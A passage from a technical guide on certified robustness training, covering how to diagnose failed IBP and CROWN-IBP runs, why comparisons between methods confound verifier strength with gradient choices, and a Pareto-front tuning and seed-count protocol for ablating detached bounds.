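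At the end of training, the slopes and intercepts of more than 98% of neurons therefore no longer depend on the exact intermediate bounds. This makes it plausible that detaching has little effect at that stage, but does not prove it. The seven-layer network has about 230,000 ReLU neurons, so the remaining 1.69% is about 3,900 neurons per image. These neurons may also be concentrated in images that are hard to certify, which have the most influence on the loss. Mao and colleagues also use loss fusion, which adds a gradient path through the margin's IBP interval. This path can matter even if every neuron is stable.

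The program should also log the average interval width in each layer, the share of inactive neurons, the time per update and the peak memory. Timings should exclude the first few updates, and the program should wait for the graphics processor to finish before it reads the clock. Computing a tighter bound on a few images is practical even when training with it is not. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* reports 0.006 seconds per image for IBP, 0.011 for CROWN-IBP and 0.25 for CROWN.

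Logging should begin with the first update, because jumps in the bound may harm training early on and disappear by the end. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* found that the bound used in training is usually the tightest on the resulting network, so the log should include at least one other bound.

### Diagnosing failed runs

Different faults can produce the same symptom. The following checks help to tell them apart:

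| Symptom | Possible cause | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging loss | ε rises too fast | The loss recovers from a saved checkpoint when ε stays constant |
| | Learning rate too high | The same update lowers the loss on its batch when made 100 times smaller |
| | Detached gradient points the wrong way | A very short step along it raises the loss, while one along the full gradient lowers it |
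| | Jump in the bound | The loss rises abruptly where a lower slope switches |
| Dead neurons | Ramp too short | A longer ramp leaves fewer neurons inactive on every training image |
| | Missing gradient path | The certified loss gives a whole layer zero gradient while its neurons are still active |
| Bounds that never tighten | Wrong loss weights | The log shows κ near 1, or ε stuck near zero |
| | Detached intermediate bounds | Intervals narrow after the path is restored in a copy of the run |
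| | CROWN's slope rule | Setting the lower slopes to 0 tightens the bound on the same weights |

The step tests for a diverging loss should use the same images and plain gradient steps, because Adam's momentum can point in a different direction from the current gradient. If even a very short step along the full gradient raises the loss, the finite-difference test should come next.

A network can have few active neurons without anything being wrong. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with TAPS and MTL-IBP had more inactive neurons than those trained with IBP, yet reached higher certified accuracy. The concern is neurons that stay inactive on every training image.

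Loose interval bounds can also be harmless. For the CIFAR-10 MTL-IBP network at ε = 2/255, IBP certified only 0.62% of test images, while a complete verifier certified 64.41%. Anyone training with SABR or MTL-IBP should therefore run a complete verifier on a few hundred images before concluding that training has failed.

### Why method comparisons do not isolate gradients

Mao and colleagues tuned all methods in one library with the same seven-layer network, so their results are more comparable than numbers from separate papers. The first three columns below give certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 under verifiers of increasing strength. The last column gives the full verification result at ε = 8/255. MN-BaB is a branch-and-bound verifier.

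| Training method | IBP | CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB | MN-BaB, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 35.41% |

At ε = 2/255, MTL-IBP ranks last with an IBP verifier and first with MN-BaB. A fair comparison of two gradient choices therefore needs the same verifier and time limit for both, especially if one choice leads to looser intervals.

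CROWN-IBP beats IBP by 1.12 points at ε = 2/255 and trails it by 2.69 at ε = 8/255. Tuning gave both methods the same settings at each radius, so differences in settings don't explain these gaps. But the methods also use different bounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any difference in their gradients. MTL-IBP also adds an attack and balances its loss terms differently. Its lead over IBP at ε = 8/255 is only 0.13 points, less than the variation between random seeds.

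The improvement over earlier papers is just as hard to attribute. For IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The new library reached 93.18% with the published settings and 93.80% after tuning. This suggests tuning mattered more here, but Mao and colleagues maintain that the effects of implementation and tuning cannot be fully separated. The earlier figure was the best of three seeds, and the repaired batch normalisation made new settings available for tuning.

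Kaulen and colleagues checked their code by retraining published configurations. At ε = 2/255, their IBP result was within 0.4 points of the original. At ε = 8/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 32.33% under an incomplete verifier, compared with the published 34.64%. The 2.31-point gap is large for a study of detaching, although they call the differences negligible.

### Equal tuning over the whole trade-off

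Even in one codebase, testing both gradient choices at one shared configuration can favour either of them. Kaulen and colleagues compare methods by their Pareto fronts instead. A configuration is on the front if no other configuration improves one accuracy, ordinary or certified, without lowering the other. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Search jointly over the learning rate, optimiser, ramp length, training radius and method-specific settings such as κ and β. A statistical model of earlier results chooses each new configuration. Three searches of 100 trials each use different random seeds.
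2. Measure ordinary accuracy and estimate certified accuracy with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, which are much cheaper than a complete verifier.
3. Combine the three fronts, group nearly identical configurations, and run a complete verifier on one configuration from each group.

Some rankings changed in the new comparison. On TinyImageNet, Mao and colleagues reported certified accuracies of 22.14% for CROWN-IBP and 20.96% for SABR. The new search raised SABR to 28.86% but CROWN-IBP only to 22.20%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network had higher ordinary and certified accuracy than their IBP network. In the new comparison, IBP and CROWN-IBP were best where ordinary accuracy was high, while SABR and MTL-IBP were best where certified accuracy was high. At ε = 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP reached the combined front, although CROWN-IBP improved to 76.33% ordinary and 60.94%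 certified accuracy.

This protocol suits an ablation of detaching because detaching can act like a change in κ. If that were its only effect, the attached and detached versions would trace nearly the same front but reach each point at a different κ. A gap along the whole front would be evidence of a further effect. Both versions need the same search budget, and the search should use held-out training images. Kaulen and colleagues found that tuning on the test set, as many researchers do, produced better-looking fronts than tuning on a validation set.

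The low-compute estimate of certified accuracy is good enough for this search in some settings. Its rank correlation with the complete verifier's result was 0.85 for CROWN-IBP at ε = 2/255 and 1.00 at ε = 8/255, though each of these figures is based on ten or fewer configurations. For MTL-IBP at ε = 2/255, the correlation was only 0.33.

For CROWN-IBP at ε = 2/255, the search took 318 hours and verifying the front took another 752, each using one GPU at a time. Reducing the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image preserved most of the CIFAR-10 fronts and, for MTL-IBP, cut verification from 1,311 to 208 hours. That is about a sixfold saving, although Kaulen and colleagues describe it as more than tenfold. Reducing the number of trials degraded the fronts more.

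After the search, the best configurations of both versions need retraining with new seeds. Kaulen and colleagues trained each configuration only once during the search, and some were no longer on the Pareto front after retraining. They treat differences of up to 0.5 points as insignificant.

The number of seeds needed depends on the radius. If both versions have standard deviation s over n seeds, the standard error of the difference between their averages is s · √(2/n). For CROWN-IBP, Mao and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.58 points at ε = 2/255 and 0.18 at ε = 8/255, each from three seeds. At ε = 2/255, each version would need about 11 seeds for a difference of half a point to equal two standard errors. At ε = 8/255, two seeds would be enough if the estimate of 0.18 were exact, but five would be safer.

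The smaller radius is still better for detecting an effect, because the linear bound dominates the certified loss there until the end of training. In the CROWN-IBP configurations that Kaulen and colleagues list for CIFAR-10, β ended between 0.87 and 1 at ε = 2/255, but between 0 and 0.06 at ε = 8/255.
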